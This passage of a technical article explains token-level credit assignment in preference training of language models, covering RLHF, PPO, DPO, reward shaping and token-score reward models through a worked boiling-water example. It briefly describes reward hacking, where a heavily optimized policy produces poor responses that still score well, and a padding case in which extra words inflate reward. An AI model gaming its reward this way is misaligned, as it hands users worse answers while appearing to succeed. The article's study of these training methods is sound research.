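# Token-Level Credit Assignment in Preference Training of Language Models

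## How preference training scores a whole response

Preference training adjusts a language model to produce responses people prefer. People compare two or more responses to the same prompt and say which is better, and a training algorithm then makes responses like the preferred ones more probable. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to train the InstructGPT family of models, and OpenAI later said it used much the same methods for ChatGPT.

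A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. But the people comparing responses judge the finished text. Token-level credit assignment means working out how much each token contributed to that judgment.

Suppose a labeler compares two answers to the question "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" and prefers "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius" to "Water boils at 90 degrees Celsius". If each word counts as one token (real systems often split text differently), each answer has six tokens, and the two differ only in the number. But the label applies to the whole answer and doesn't record that the number was the reason for the preference. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "granularity mismatch" because the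 feedback is about whole sequences, while training adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens.

Credit is harder to assign in responses much longer than six words. Zhang's survey of credit assignment for language models, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), puts early RLHF responses at around 500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, averages about 23,000 tokens on hard competition mathematics.

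### Text as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and collects rewards along the way. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) and *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) both describe text generation in these terms. The state is the prompt together with all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Each action appends the chosen token to the text, so the next state is certain once the model has picked a token. The process ends when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

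The policy is the language model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the response, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position *t*. In the boiling-water example, the fourth decision determines whether the answer is correct. The state is then the question plus "Water boils at", and the policy might give "100" a probability of 0.6 and "90" a probability of 0.1. At the fifth decision, "degrees" is a sensible continuation whether or not the policy has already made the mistake.

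A coarser description treats the whole response as a single action. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where each pull gives one payout. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes InstructGPT this way: the environment presents a prompt, receives a response, gives one reward and ends the episode. Classical RLHF mixes this description with the token-level one.

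### From comparisons to a score

Comparisons are not yet numbers, and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people will prefer one response to the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

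The subscripts *w* and *l* mark the winning and losing responses, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the answer with 100 has a score of 2 and the answer with 90 a score of −1. The gap is 3, and σ(3) is about 0.95, so the model predicts that 95% of judgments will favor 100. Scores of 12 and 9 would give the same prediction, because only the gap matters and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

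A reward model is a neural network that estimates these scores. In the standard design, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, engineers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into one number. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

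averaged over the collected pairs, where φ stands for the reward model's parameters. With scores of 2 and −1 the loss on the boiling-water pair is about 0.05. With the scores the wrong way round it would be about 3.05, and training would push them apart in the right direction. The output is a sequence-level reward, one number for the whole response.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. These comparisons are noisy, which affects any method that derives token scores from them. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the preferences of labelers whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6% accuracy.

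### The reward in PPO

With a reward model in hand, the next step is to change the policy so that its responses score higher. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) established the recipe for language models: fit a reward model to human comparisons, then optimize against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017 that limits how far the policy can move in a single update. The objective has two parts:

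$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which training started. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty is needed because a reward model is only an approximation, and a heavily optimized policy tends to produce poor responses that score well, a failure known as reward hacking.

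PPO expects a reward at every step, but the reward model supplies one number at the end. Zhong and colleagues give the way in which common open-source implementations fill the gap:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} & \text{if } t < T \\[2ex] r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} & \text{if } t = T \end{cases}$$

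Every token incurs a KL penalty, and the learned score goes to the last token alone. In a real system that is normally the end-of-sequence token. With words as tokens and no end marker, it is "Celsius". Leaving out the KL term, the rewards in the example are these:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | Water | boils | at | 100 | degrees | Celsius |
| Learned reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
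| Rejected answer | Water | boils | at | 90 | degrees | Celsius |
| Learned reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

So the score falls on a word that is the same in both answers, and the number that determined the score gets zero. The KL term varies from token to token, but it measures drift from the reference model, not quality. With β at 0.05, one of the values in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a policy that gives "100" twice the probability it has under the reference model receives a penalty of about 0.035 on that word, even though the change makes the correct answer more likely.

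PPO does some credit assignment of its own by training a value function alongside the policy. The value function estimates the expected reward from a partly written response. Suppose it gives 0.5 after "Water boils at", 2 if the next word is "100" and −1 if it is "90". The estimate then changes by +1.5 for "100" and −1.5 for "90". Adding this change to any reward on the token itself gives an estimate of the token's advantage, which is how much better it is than the policy's average choice at that point. A perfect value function would therefore be enough to identify the number as the token that raised or lowered the expected reward. But the value function also has to learn from end-of-response scores, and Zhang describes the quality of its estimates for language models as still debated.

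Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, doubted that modeling partial responses is worthwhile. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue, and varied how much PPO relied on the value function's intermediate estimates rather than the reward received. PPO reached lower rewards the more it relied on the estimates. REINFORCE, a much simpler algorithm, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across their models and datasets. They concluded that a response can be treated as a single action when only complete responses receive a reward. Their experiments leave open whether token rewards from another source would help.

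Several later algorithms drop the value function. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues favored, samples several responses, called rollouts, to the same prompt. It subtracts the average score of the other rollouts from each rollout's score, and every token in that rollout gets the result as its advantage. If the two boiling-water answers were the only rollouts, each word of the good one would get +3 and each word of the bad one −3. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now common in training reasoning models, also normally gives every token in a response the same advantage.

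Some of this has changed since the founding papers. Lambert's November 2026 edition reports that KL penalties have become less common as training has shifted toward reasoning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples of training without a KL penalty. Preference training is also now one of several stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. But Lambert still describes the reward in RLHF as usually one number for the complete response.

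### Direct preference optimization

Direct alignment goes from preference pairs to a trained policy without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It starts from the same objective as PPO. For any reward *r*, the policy that maximizes the objective has a known form:

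$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, take the reference model and make each response more or less probable according to its reward. The factor *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities sum to one, and nobody can compute it in practice, since it runs over every possible response. But the equation also works backward, from policy to reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

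The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the troublesome term cancels. Putting the remainder into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of the optimal one, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

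When training starts, the policy and reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly.

PPO typically keeps up to four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. It also needs no rollouts, because it learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, so training resembles ordinary supervised learning. In the 2023 experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue.

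DPO still has the mismatch between responses and tokens. Its original derivation treats the whole response as one action, although the probabilities in the loss are products over tokens, which gives each token its own log-ratio reward. In the boiling-water pair, "Water boils at" contributes equally to both sides and cancels, but "degrees" and "Celsius" remain because they follow different numbers. DPO therefore makes "degrees" less probable after "90", though there is nothing wrong with that word.

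### Credit-assignment models and AI annotators

Asking people which tokens they liked is impractical for responses of thousands of tokens, so researchers have turned to automatic methods, which fall roughly into two families.

A credit-assignment model is an auxiliary model that turns preferences or scores for whole responses into a separate reward for each token. Yang and colleagues trained one so that its token scores, when combined, rank whole responses in the same order as the preferences. Zhong and colleagues first trained a model with DPO, then took token rewards from its probabilities. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a related method that needs no new model. It divides the reward model's score among the tokens according to that model's own attention weights, which determine how strongly each token influences the computation.

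An AI annotator is a language model that marks, criticizes or rewrites parts of a response so that its tokens can be labeled. *Beyond Imitation* (2023) contrasts initial responses with revised ones. In *TLCR* (2024), GPT-4 compares the rejected response with the preferred one, then rewrites the rejected one with as few changes as possible. In the boiling-water pair, it would presumably change "90" to "100", which would label "90" as negative, "100" as positive and the other ten words as neutral. The families overlap, because TLCR then trains a second model on these labels to score new text.

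In *T-REG* (December 2024), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues raised concerns about the quality and reliability of rewards that come from a trained credit-assignment model or from AI annotators. They argued that these models make errors, and that training on those errors may make the policy worse. As stated, the argument is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't include a measurement of the harm. A token reward with mistakes in it could still be more useful than one that is zero on five words out of six. Zhou and colleagues still use automatic token scores, which they get by prompting a language model, but only to regularize training on whole-response preferences.

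Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that if preferences are noisy and concern only complete responses, dividing the reward more finely can amplify the noise and make training less stable. They prefer to divide the score among sentences first, then allow a limited adjustment among the words of each sentence. In a one-sentence answer, such as the one about boiling water, only that adjustment would give some words more credit than others.

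## What credit for a token means and what preferences reveal about it

Papers on language models use a token's "credit" to mean at least four different quantities. These can give the same token different scores, and preferences over whole responses determine only some of them. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that many papers treat an action's influence on the outcome as its credit without formally defining the term, and that deep reinforcement learning has no agreed quantity to check its measures against.

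### Four meanings of credit

In the boiling-water example, suppose the policy follows "Water boils at" with "100" with probability 0.6, "90" with probability 0.1, and some other number with probability 0.3. It always continues with "degrees Celsius". As before, the answer with 100 scores 2, the answer with 90 scores −1, and the whole reward arrives at the last word. Answers with any other number score −2. The example ignores the KL penalty.

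- The immediate reward is what the token earns at its own step. It is 0 for both "100" and "90".
- The expected return, written Q, is the average sum of rewards from this token onward if the policy writes the rest. It is 2 for "100" and −1 for "90".
- The advantage is Q minus the value function V. The probabilities above give V = 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.5, so the advantage is again 1.5 for "100" and −1.5 for "90".
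- The counterfactual difference is the change in score from having this token and not some other one in its place. For "100" as against "90" it is 2 − (−1) = 3.

The word "Celsius" separates these quantities further. Suppose that an answer ending in "Fahrenheit" scores −2 with either number.

| Token | Immediate reward | Q | Advantage | Counterfactual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "100" | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 (against "90") |
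| "Celsius" after "100" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 (against "Fahrenheit") |
| "90" | 0 | −1 | −1.5 | −3 (against "100") |
| "Celsius" after "90" | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 (against "Fahrenheit") |

Q gives "Celsius" in the second answer a low value because of a mistake two words earlier. The advantage of "Celsius" is zero because the policy always writes it, so training cannot improve the policy by making it more likely. But the correct answer depends even more on "Celsius" than on "100" if the alternative is "Fahrenheit".

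A counterfactual difference has no definite value until someone names the alternative. Zhang therefore defines credit as a contrast with a declared distribution *q* of replacement tokens:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{response with } a) - R(\text{response with } a')\big], \qquad a' \sim q$$

Both responses start from the same state and continue under the same policy, length limit and scoring rule. The contrast depends on *q*. If *q* is the policy itself, replacements for "100" score 0.5 on average and the contrast is 1.5, which is the advantage.

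### Different token rewards, same preferences

To connect token rewards with preferences, Zhong and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues both use a Bradley–Terry model in which the score of a response is the sum of its token rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s_t^w, a_t^w) - \sum_t r(s_t^l, a_t^l)\Big)$$

Here *s* is the state and *a* is the next token. Only the totals affect the probability. Consider two ways of assigning rewards to the boiling-water pair:

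| | Water | boils | at | 100 or 90 | degrees | Celsius | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment A, answer with 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Assignment A, answer with 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Assignment B, answer with 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Assignment B, answer with 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Both predict that people prefer the answer with 100 about 95% of the time and have the same training loss. Asking more people about the same pair would not help choose between them.

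### Potential-based shaping

A and B belong to an infinite family of equivalent assignments. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described the family for reinforcement learning in general. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives a number to each state. Then change the rewards to

$$r'(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

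This version has no discounting, which suits text generation. To turn A into B, let Φ be −2 after "Water boils at 100" and after "Water boils at 100 degrees". Let it be 1 at the same points in the answer with 90, and 0 everywhere else. The reward for "100" becomes 2 − 2 = 0, and the reward for "Celsius" becomes 0 + 0 − (−2) = 2.

When the changes in potential are added up over a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. The starting value is the same for every response to a prompt, so if Φ is zero at the end, all total rewards shift by the same amount and the optimal policy stays the same. This also holds with a KL penalty, because the optimal policy still depends only on the differences between totals. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

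Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed why the potential has to be zero at the end of an episode. In his example, one action ends the episode with a reward of 0 and another ends it with a reward of 100. If the two end states have potentials of 1,000 and 10, the undiscounted totals become 1,000 and 110, so the learner prefers the worse ending. The potential has to be zero wherever an episode stops, including where a language model's response is cut off at the length limit.

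In ordinary text generation, potential shaping is the only ambiguity. Suppose the totals of two token-reward functions differ by the same constant *c* on every complete response to a prompt. Because each partial response has exactly one history, we can define Φ at each partial response as the difference accumulated so far, minus *c*. This Φ is zero at every ending, and shaping with it turns one function into the other. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved the corresponding result for a broad class of decision problems. Even unlimited comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes at steps that can never occur.

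So preferences determine neither the immediate reward nor Q, which for "Celsius" after "100" is 0 under A and 2 under B. But advantages and counterfactual differences are the same under both assignments, because they compare complete responses that share a beginning. Preferences can therefore determine a token's advantage for a given policy, but only if the Bradley–Terry model is right and the comparisons cover the responses that the policy might write.

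Advantages are also safe to use as rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that using any policy's advantage function as a token reward leaves the best policy the same as under the original reward. In text generation, this is a case of shaping, with that policy's value function as the potential. They also proved that Q can fail as a reward. In their counterexample, the best policy under Q falls short of the best policy under the original reward by at least a third of the reward range. The boiling-water example suggests one way this can happen. If every word after "at" in the correct answer receives its Q of 2, padding the answer increases the total reward by 2 points for each harmless extra word.

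The log-ratio reward from DPO fits the same pattern. Rafailov and colleagues show that for an exactly optimal policy

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

where *V*\* is the optimal value function, with the KL penalty included. The log-ratio is thus a shaped version of the reward. It can guide a policy correctly even though its value on a single token may be very different from *r*.

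### What a shared reward function adds

A credit-assignment model is a single function that has to fit thousands of comparisons, so it cannot label each response separately. This rules out dividing each score equally, which would give "Water" a reward of 1/3 in the good answer and −1/6 in the bad one. The prompt and the word are the same in both answers, so any function of the state and the next token must give "Water" the same reward in both. Assignments A and B both remain possible, and they would remain possible even if people compared every response the model could write.

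Anything more has to come from limits on what the reward function can represent. If the reward for a word can depend only on the word itself, then "Celsius" and the other shared words contribute equally to both answers and cancel, so "100" must earn 3 points more than "90". This seems to assign credit well here, but the assumption is false because "90" is the right number in an answer about the degrees in a right angle.

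Neural networks have looser restrictions that are harder to state. After many comparisons, a network might learn that "Celsius" rarely separates good answers from bad ones, and give it little credit. That would be a sensible generalization, but high accuracy at predicting preferences would not confirm that the network had made it, because assignment B could be just as accurate.

In their theoretical analysis, Zhong and colleagues assume that a token's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their measure of uncertainty sums these features over each complete response before comparing the pair, so the data provide information only about weights that affect the totals. Their guarantee therefore concerns the quality of the resulting policy, not the accuracy of individual token rewards.

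Asking labelers different questions could in principle settle the matter. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of trajectory fragments determine the reward of every possible step. The result requires very flexible comparisons, including a single step against nothing, and labeler errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. People also probably could not judge a fragment such as "100" without thinking about the sentence it leads to. If they did think ahead, their answers would reflect something closer to Q or the advantage than to the immediate reward.

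### How much token rewards could speed up a search

Preferences may not reveal token rewards, but token rewards would be useful if they could be obtained another way. Zhong and colleagues support this with a result about searching for the best response. In their setting, the vocabulary has *A* tokens and every response has length *H*. An ideal policy π\*, which they compare to a powerful model such as GPT-4, defines the rewards. A response's reward is the logarithm of its probability under π\*, and a token's reward is the logarithm of its probability under π\* given the text before it. The learner submits complete responses and sees either the total reward for each response or the reward for every token in it.

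They assume that at least one response has a probability of *A*<sup>−ξ</sup> or more under the ideal policy π\*. A small ξ means that π\* concentrates on a few responses. Their proposition is that the search needs *A*<sup>*H*</sup> responses with sequence-level rewards but only *A*<sup>min(ξ+1, *H*)</sup> with token-level rewards.

With *A* = 2, *H* = 3 and ξ = 1, there are eight possible responses, and the best has a probability of at least 1/2. Call the tokens a and b, and suppose that the best response is bbb, with probability 1/2. Suppose also that a response starts with a with probability 1/4, starts with ba with probability 1/8, and is bba with probability 1/8. Adding a token can never make a text more probable. Once a beginning falls below 1/2, the learner can therefore discard every response that starts that way:

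| Response tried | First beginning below 1/2 | Responses eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| aaa | a (1/4) | aaa, aab, aba, abb |
| baa | ba (1/8) | baa, bab |
| bba | bba (1/8) | bba |
| bbb | none | none; this is the best response |

The search takes four tries. With only totals, a low score for aaa says nothing specific about aab, so the learner may have to try all eight. (In both counts the last try only confirms what elimination has already shown.)

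The proposition's bound is too low for longer responses. Suppose *A* = 2 and ξ = 1 as before, but the best response has ten tokens and a probability of 1/2, and each of the ten branches off it has a probability of 1/20. A wrong try may eliminate only one branch, so the search can take eleven tries (ten wrong ones and then the best response), while the bound is four. Multiplying the bound by *H* corrects this, because at most *A*<sup>ξ</sup> beginnings of any given length can have a probability of *A*<sup>−ξ</sup> or more. The corrected bound is still far below *A*<sup>*H*</sup> when ξ is small.

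Even so, neither search resembles practical training, which starts from a model that already writes plausible responses. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a best response of 500 tokens with a typical token probability of 0.7, ξ is about 16.5 and the bound with token rewards exceeds 10<sup>80</sup> tries.

A more basic problem is that the proposition assumes the learner sees the true token rewards. These rewards are very informative because they are log probabilities, which are never positive, so later tokens cannot raise the total after a bad beginning. If the learner received the same totals only at the last token, as in assignment B, it would be back to eight tries. The proposition therefore shows the value of extra feedback from an ideal policy, but not that a learner gains the same advantage by inferring token rewards from whole-response preferences, as Zhong and colleagues' training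 algorithm does.

### Outcome feedback against process feedback

Other theoretical work gives a less favorable picture of step-by-step feedback. It distinguishes outcome feedback, a single reward for the whole response, from process feedback, a reward for each step. Jia and colleagues showed that learning from outcome feedback is statistically no harder, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps *H*. Their method fits step rewards whose sums match the observed totals, then gives these rewards to an algorithm designed for process feedback. The error in the estimated performance of a policy is at most proportional to

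$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of scored responses, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The coverage coefficient *C* is the largest ratio between how often a policy under consideration takes some action in some state and how often that happens in the data. The theorem assumes a fixed dataset, good coverage and a true reward function among the candidates.

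Totals can be enough even though errors on different steps might cancel. Suppose the fitted rewards are too high before some state and too low after it. If many histories lead into that state and many continuations lead out of it, the errors can cancel in every combination only if all the histories have nearly the same error. Such an error is a potential, which is harmless.

This argument fails for text because the state includes everything written so far, so different histories never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting their coverage coefficient essentially becomes a ratio of probabilities for whole responses, which can grow exponentially with length. If a policy doubles the probability of each token, the ratio is 64 for a six-token response and 2<sup>500</sup> for a 500-token response. Guarantees for process feedback use the same coefficient, so the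 theorem does not imply an exponential advantage for either kind of feedback, but both guarantees can become useless.

The polynomial factors are also large. An error proportional to *H*<sup>3/2</sup> means the guarantee requires data proportional to *H*<sup>3</sup>, which for 500 steps is 125 million times some base amount. This is an upper bound, and real problems may need far less. When the data are preferences instead of numerical totals, the error bound gains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the scores, because when people almost always prefer one response, their choices give little information about how much better it is.

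The two theories are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data. Zhong and colleagues' learner starts with no useful data, and uniformly random responses would cover the best response with a coefficient of *A*<sup>*H*</sup>. Jia and colleagues assume good coverage and conclude that any practical gap between the two kinds of feedback probably comes from the algorithms. Token rewards could therefore still help in practice, for instance by making updates less noisy.

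The equivalence between outcome and process feedback does not hold under every measure of difficulty. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that collect their own data. With good coverage, they found outcome feedback almost as efficient as process feedback, and they extended the result to preferences. But they also constructed two-step problems, with a reward that depends on *d* unknown parameters, in which process feedback needs a number of episodes roughly proportional to *d*<sup>2</sup> and outcome feedback needs a number exponential in *d*. They also showed that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely in the worst case, because the learner gets stuck where new data cannot correct the model. They avoid this by fitting the reward model and the value function together.

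*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) quantifies the gap for a narrower task, training a verifier to check chains of reasoning. The verifier has to work out which of *n* steps went wrong from the final answer alone. Under the paper's assumptions, outcome feedback requires about *n*/ln *n* times as many examples. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100, a substantial increase but consistent with a polynomial gap.

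### When data identify the effect of a token

Counterfactual differences are the most direct meaning of credit, and Zhang gives two results on when data can reveal them. In the first, which concerns experiments, an experimenter returns to the state just before the token, inserts the original token in one copy and a replacement in the other, and has the same policy finish both under the same scoring rule. The average difference in score is then an unbiased estimate of the contrast Δ. In the boiling-water example, the experimenter returns to "Water boils at" and continues once with each number. Using the same random numbers for both continuations may make the estimate less noisy but does not change what it estimates.

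Existing records need stronger assumptions. Among cases with the same state, the choice of token must be unrelated to how well each option would have turned out, and both tokens must have some chance of appearing. The second result shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose a model calls a tool exactly when a hidden condition holds, which is half of the time. The visible text is always the same, and every recorded attempt succeeds, with a reward of 1. Two different worlds fit this record:

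| Hidden condition | Recorded action | Recorded reward | Reward for the other action in world 1 | Reward for the other action in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Call the tool | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Does not hold | Skip the tool | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, calling the tool raises the reward by 1 when the condition holds and makes no difference otherwise, so its average effect is +1/2. In world 2, calling the tool makes no difference when the condition holds and lowers the reward by 1 otherwise, so its average effect is −1/2. No method that uses only the text, the actions and the rewards can distinguish the two worlds, however many records it has, so no such method can determine even the sign of the credit.

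An ordinary response from a single policy is an easier case, because the policy chooses each token from the visible text, which researchers can restore to a good approximation. But a preference dataset may combine responses from several models. Stronger models might write "100" more often and also write better explanations after it. The number would then be associated with higher scores partly because of which model wrote the response, and the text does not record that.

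Zhang ranks evidence about credit in four tiers, from highest to lowest: experiments from a restored state, recorded comparisons that meet the assumptions above, counterfactuals computed with a model, and predictions or other proxies. Value functions, AI judges and ratios of policy probabilities belong in the lower two tiers unless researchers check them against real continuations or interventions. Most credit-assignment models and AI annotators also start in the lower two tiers. Zhang accepts that signals from any tier can be useful.

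## Reward models that learn token scores from whole-response preferences

An ordinary reward model gives a score at every token of a response, but its training uses only the last one. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested whether the earlier scores are also informative. He trained reward models from seven language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, then used their scores halfway through two responses to predict which one the dataset marks as better. These predictions were right 48% to 60% of the time, which is close to chance. Predictions from the last-token scores were right 84% to 94% of the time.

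Useful token scores therefore need a training objective of their own. The usual design has three steps. A network gives each token a score $r_\phi(s_t, a_t)$, which can depend only on the text up to and including that token. An aggregation function *f*, such as a sum or an average, combines the scores into one number for the response:

$$g(x,y) = f\big(r_\phi(s_1,a_1), \ldots, r_\phi(s_T,a_T)\big)$$

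Training then adjusts the network so that preferred responses get higher numbers than rejected ones. It uses the same whole-response comparisons as an ordinary reward model, without token labels. Many different sets of token scores fit these comparisons equally well, so which tokens receive credit depends heavily on the limits on the scores and the choice of *f*.

### Scores between 0 and 1

Yang and colleagues keep every token score between 0 and 1. They sample *K* responses to a prompt from the policy, rank them from best to worst, and train the network to make that ranking probable:

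$$P(y^1 \succ \cdots \succ y^K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{g(x,y^k)}}{\sum_{i=k}^{K} e^{g(x,y^i)}}$$

Each factor is the probability that a response beats all those ranked below it. If three responses have aggregates of 2, 1 and 0, the best one comes first with probability 0.67, and the second-best then beats the worst with probability 0.73. The whole ranking therefore has probability 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49. With two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

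As a side effect, the limits on the scores push training to spread credit onto the decisive word's neighbors when people's preferences are strong. In the boiling-water pair, "Water boils at" gets the same scores in both answers, so it cancels out. The scores of the remaining three words can each differ by at most 1. If only the number's score differs, the gap is at most 1, and the model predicts that at most 73% of people will prefer the correct answer. To predict 95%, it needs a gap of 3, which requires the maximum score for "100", "degrees" and "Celsius" in the good answer and zero for "90" and the two harmless words after it in the bad one.

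### Sums, averages and the length of answers

Adding up scores is the classical choice in robotics, where a robot that stays upright longer has done better. In text, it favors longer responses, because every extra token adds a positive score. Yang and colleagues give the example of two responses with 5 and 15 tokens, in which every token scores 1. The totals are 5 and 15, so the model assigns a probability above 99.99% that people prefer the longer one. If they actually prefer the shorter one, training has to bring the longer one's average score below 1/3 to rank the two correctly.

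Yang and colleagues consider three alternatives. The average multiplies the mean token score by *C*, the average length of the *K* responses, to keep the result on the same scale as a sum:

$$g_{\text{avg}} = \frac{C}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_\phi(s_t,a_t)$$

The soft maximum suits tasks in which a few key tokens make the response good:

$$g_{\max} = C\,\beta \log \sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{r_\phi(s_t,a_t)/\beta}$$

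Here β is a temperature, unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Replacing β with −β gives the soft minimum, for tasks in which the weakest tokens matter most. With β at 2, the value in their experiments, the two example responses come out as follows:

| Aggregation | 5 tokens | 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 15 |
| Average | 10 | 10 |
| Soft maximum | 42.2 | 64.2 |
| Soft minimum | −22.2 | −44.2 |

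Only the average is neutral to length. When all tokens have the same score, the soft maximum adds a term *C*β log *T*, which grows with length, and the soft minimum subtracts it. At this temperature, the soft maximum favors the longer response by 22 points, more than the sum does, and the soft minimum favors the shorter one by 22. The formula doesn't support Yang and colleagues' description of the soft minimum as unaffected by length. The soft maximum also doesn't pick out key tokens very strongly, since a token with a score of 1 has only about 1.65 times as much influence on it as a token with a score of 0.

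They tested the method in 2023 on small models, with automatic metrics in place of human preferences. In one task, a model summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a human-written summary. Averaging the token scores gave 40.94, the soft minimum 40.78, summing 40.70 and the soft maximum 39.98. The length bias of the sum therefore lowered the result by about a quarter of a point. Replacing the token scores with a single score for each summary lowered it more, to 40.20.

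In the other task, a model wrote short prompts to help a second model classify film reviews. With five-token prompts, the token-level method reached 92.6% accuracy, 2.1 points more than RLPrompt, an earlier method that learns from a score for the finished prompt. The lead grew to 10.2 points with 10 tokens and 15.7 with 20. The lead would grow this way if a single score became less informative as texts got longer, but Yang and colleagues hadn't tuned either method for the longer prompts. Both methods got worse as prompts got longer, and the longer prompts from the token-level method mostly repeated words such as "Movie".

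### Training the policy and updating the scores

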